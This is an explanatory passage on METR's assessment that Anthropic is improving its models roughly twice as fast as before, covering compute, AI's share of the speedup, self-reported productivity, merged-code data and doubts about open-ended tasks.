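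After also considering evidence outside the index, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR had expected a smaller result because progress depends on growing compute and runs into diminishing returns, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

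METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens the idea that Anthropic simply began to scale up more quickly. What this means for Mythos is less clear. dprkay still found it hard to explain that model's lead without a jump in compute, and wondered whether METR was ruling out only a faster long-term trend. Outsiders cannot check METR's claim because METR could not publish the compute figures.

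Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now works at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. By the formula above, an AI contribution that large would require researchers to be about four times as productive. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

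The 80% figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more ideas. Staff said AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this might soon change.

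METR saw no evidence that shortages of compute or data, or limits on better methods, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If they don't, one of the main objections to a software feedback loop would be weaker, at least for the near future. But METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. But because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the two most disputed points, the role of compute and the contribution of AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details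 could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### A jump, a faster trend or both

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In METR's data, their scores kept rising faster than the old trend predicted. This makes it less likely that Mythos was a one-off jump after which progress continued at its old pace, though the public models alone could support that account.

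METR's scores can support either a doubling of the pace or a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers raised the 1.63 to 1.69. These are informal fits to a small number of uncertain scores.

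The blogger nostalgebraist explains the faster trend differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The industry's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models took over the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement roughly doubled on both the ordinary ECI and AECI. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same amount, instead of the whole industry speeding up twice. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

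This would make the acceleration a delayed effect of a better training method, with no need for a feedback loop. It also explains why the industry's best ECI scores show no second break. However, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, several months before Anthropic's trend changed. The company could have scaled up RL only later, but it has not published how it divided its training budget. The explanation also conflicts with METR's guess that AI causes most of the current speedup, though both could be true, since METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

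The growth of AI companies' combined revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, respectively. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Similarly, an index that tracks the best model can speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

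A one-off gain from RL should fade as RL takes up more of the training budget, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising the pace of progress if the returns to research, r, are high enough. The data cover only about a year since Anthropic's trend changed, which is too short to tell whether the trend is a steeper straight line or the start of an upward curve.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Zvi reports that the estimate in the September system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer,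 unreleased models.

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa writes that its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

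The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy relies on thresholds to determine when AI is speeding up research enough to need stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

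Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those values reaches 50% in early 2027, while an S-curve reaches it in October 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias the estimates.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, which fits what staff told METR.

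Self-reported gains are much larger. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji reactions, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, around twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the results as very weak evidence. In a broader survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that people typically estimated that AI tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Doing more tasks, or tasks that weren't worth doing before, can explain the difference.

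METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) also argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could replace researchers. The later assessment supports this second criticism, since METR found about a twofold acceleration while people still directed most of the work.

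Records of finished work avoid some of the problems of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under several standard economic models, this increase means coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, in a model where inputs multiply and coding accounts for a third of research output, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which would be false if AI systems write longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

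### Whether the acceleration extends to open-ended work

AECI measures tasks that a program or another language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speedup might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. RL also works best on tasks that can be graded automatically, so some of the measured acceleration may come from developers training models for those tasks. A speedup limited to such tasks would still be useful to a company whose researchers write and test a lot of code.

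METR says its estimate could also be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because a return to a normal pace would then look like an acceleration. But METR also lists evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that AECI has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

Naam, who is more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), even though the company's models have improved on other tests. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's work as a reason to distrust charts of benchmark progress and prefers to look at markets. Markets measure something broader than benchmarks do, but they respond slowly to new abilities and cannot reflect what investors do not know about unreleased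 models.

METR's finding could hold even if AI's results on real research tasks did not improve, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments without getting better at choosing what to study. That would fit the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but drew poor conclusions.
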